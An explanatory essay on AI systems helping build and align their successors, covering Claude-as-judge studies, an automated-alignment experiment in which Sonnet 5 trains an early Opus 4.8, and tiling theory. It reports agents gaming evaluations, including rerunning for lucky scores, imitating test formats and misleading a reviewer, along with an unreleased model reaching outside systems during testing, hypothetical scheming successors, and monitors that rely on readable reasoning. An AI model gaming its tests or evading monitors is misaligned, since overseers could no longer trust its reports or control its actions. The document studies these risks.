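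At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic estimated from past records that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. This is a real gain, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But a model that reviews another model's code might share its blind spots, and the estimate does not show how often this would happen, because the engineers had written the code behind those incidents.

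Anthropic also uses Claude to evaluate Claude. In one study, it took 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a project in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the project had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A judge that always favoured other Claude models would not have produced this difference, but the judge and the models could still share a subtler preference.

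Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much Mythos Preview increased their output. The median answer was about fourfold, which Anthropic considers too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised the company for relying on similar surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, METR argues that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also thinks the company's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. People would then have less time to check each successor, even while they were still in charge.

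People at Anthropic still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. Anthropic says it is least certain about what would happen to alignment if models built their successors without people. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or the rare misbehaviour seen today could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. OpenAI also published concerns about self-improving AI in December 2025, describing the process as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

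Engineers in other dangerous industries justify their systems with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a new model's predecessor had written the training code, run the tests or judged the results, the new model's safety case would have to include reasons to trust the predecessor in each role it played.

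Trust in a successor might also have to cover the period before release, since a model can evidently cause trouble while its makers are still deciding whether to trust it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened the limits on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

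### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the most direct test of whether a model can align its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on ten kinds of failure at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The failures included deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method.

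The scores came from Petri, an automated tool in which one model invents conversations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after full training, scored 72 percent.

This is encouraging, but the gap in ability between the two models was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

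In their main experiments, agents running on Opus 4.8 trained much smaller open models, targeting one failure at a time. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that reduced failures such as political bias and flattery of the user with little human help.

The main experiments also show how a chain could lose something gradually. To protect the models' general abilities, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on three standard tests. But the tests were small, so only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as significant. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them, and every method passed. If each generation only had to pass such a check against its predecessor,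 five successors could lose 10 points each, leaving the last 50 points below the original model without any of them failing. The same could happen to a safety property unless people compared each model with a fixed standard.

A monitor and a follow-up review by Opus 4.8 found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents imitated the format of the tests in ten attempts and tried to mislead the reviewer in eight (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). None of the cheating attempts produced a winning method.

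The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4 percent, which includes only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. Future models may not, so Anthropic considers it critical to keep them easy to monitor. An overseer that depends on reading a successor's reasoning becomes much less effective if the successor stops writing its plans down.

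### Handing over alignment research

If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, human safety researchers may not keep up. Wen and colleagues say the field already has more promising ideas than people to pursue them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sees great value in automating experimental research. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of tests on methods for evaluating AI, such as scalable oversight, techniques for seeing inside models and ways to detect deception. The improved methods would help people check the automated researchers and automate further work.

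Chen and colleagues' study gives this plan some support. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results. However, the safety researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was picked as the highest scorer of about 150, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

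The work was easy to automate because each of these failures already had a public test. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors pass. Some failures have no test yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. An agent that improves test scores has no score to improve for these failures, although they could matter most in a stronger successor.

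Alignment research might also fall behind because its experiments can be slow. Training in the main experiments took about 30 minutes per attempt, so agents could try hundreds of ideas. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and studying these would require many long trials. Progress in capabilities gives quicker feedback, so Chen and colleagues worry that automated research could improve capabilities faster than safety.

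Carlsmith recognises that his case changes if the automated researchers might be scheming, meaning that they behave well only to pursue hidden goals later. A scheming researcher might do excellent work on measurable problems and poor work wherever nobody could tell. It would also break the assumption that the steps are independent, because an agent with harmful goals might deliberately pass them on to its successor and approve the result. Every later check by a model in that chain could then fail for the same reason.

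People can reduce this risk by handing over only single, measurable tasks. But Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude surpasses the best human alignment researchers. People would then be less able to judge the work, and they would need evidence about Claude as well as its results.

This plan resembles the old problem of an agent that builds a better agent. A participant in an online discussion suggested that tiling research had partly aimed to have an AI solve its own alignment problem. Demski disagreed, saying the research's central aim was to understand when one agent can justifiably trust another. An AI that cannot justifiably trust itself may have a motive to rewrite itself and remove its safety guarantees, so he regards tiling as a precondition for many safety arguments. If researchers also understood when people can justifiably trust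 an AI, they would have a formal target for alignment.

The other participant accepted this description but noted that a self-modifying AI would still have to find changes that preserve its alignment. On that view, a tiling theorem would state what those changes must preserve.

Demski was open to help from AI with the theory itself, but he complained that models optimized for answers that looked good at the expense of correctness, so they produced fake proofs and were worse than useless for such work. His later project had Claude check its proofs in Lean, which addresses part of the complaint. The other participant expected AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but was more pessimistic about it finding the right formal descriptions of ideas such as trust. Demski thought the field needed both kinds of work and that they were hard to separate, since proving a new theorem often requires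 a new concept.
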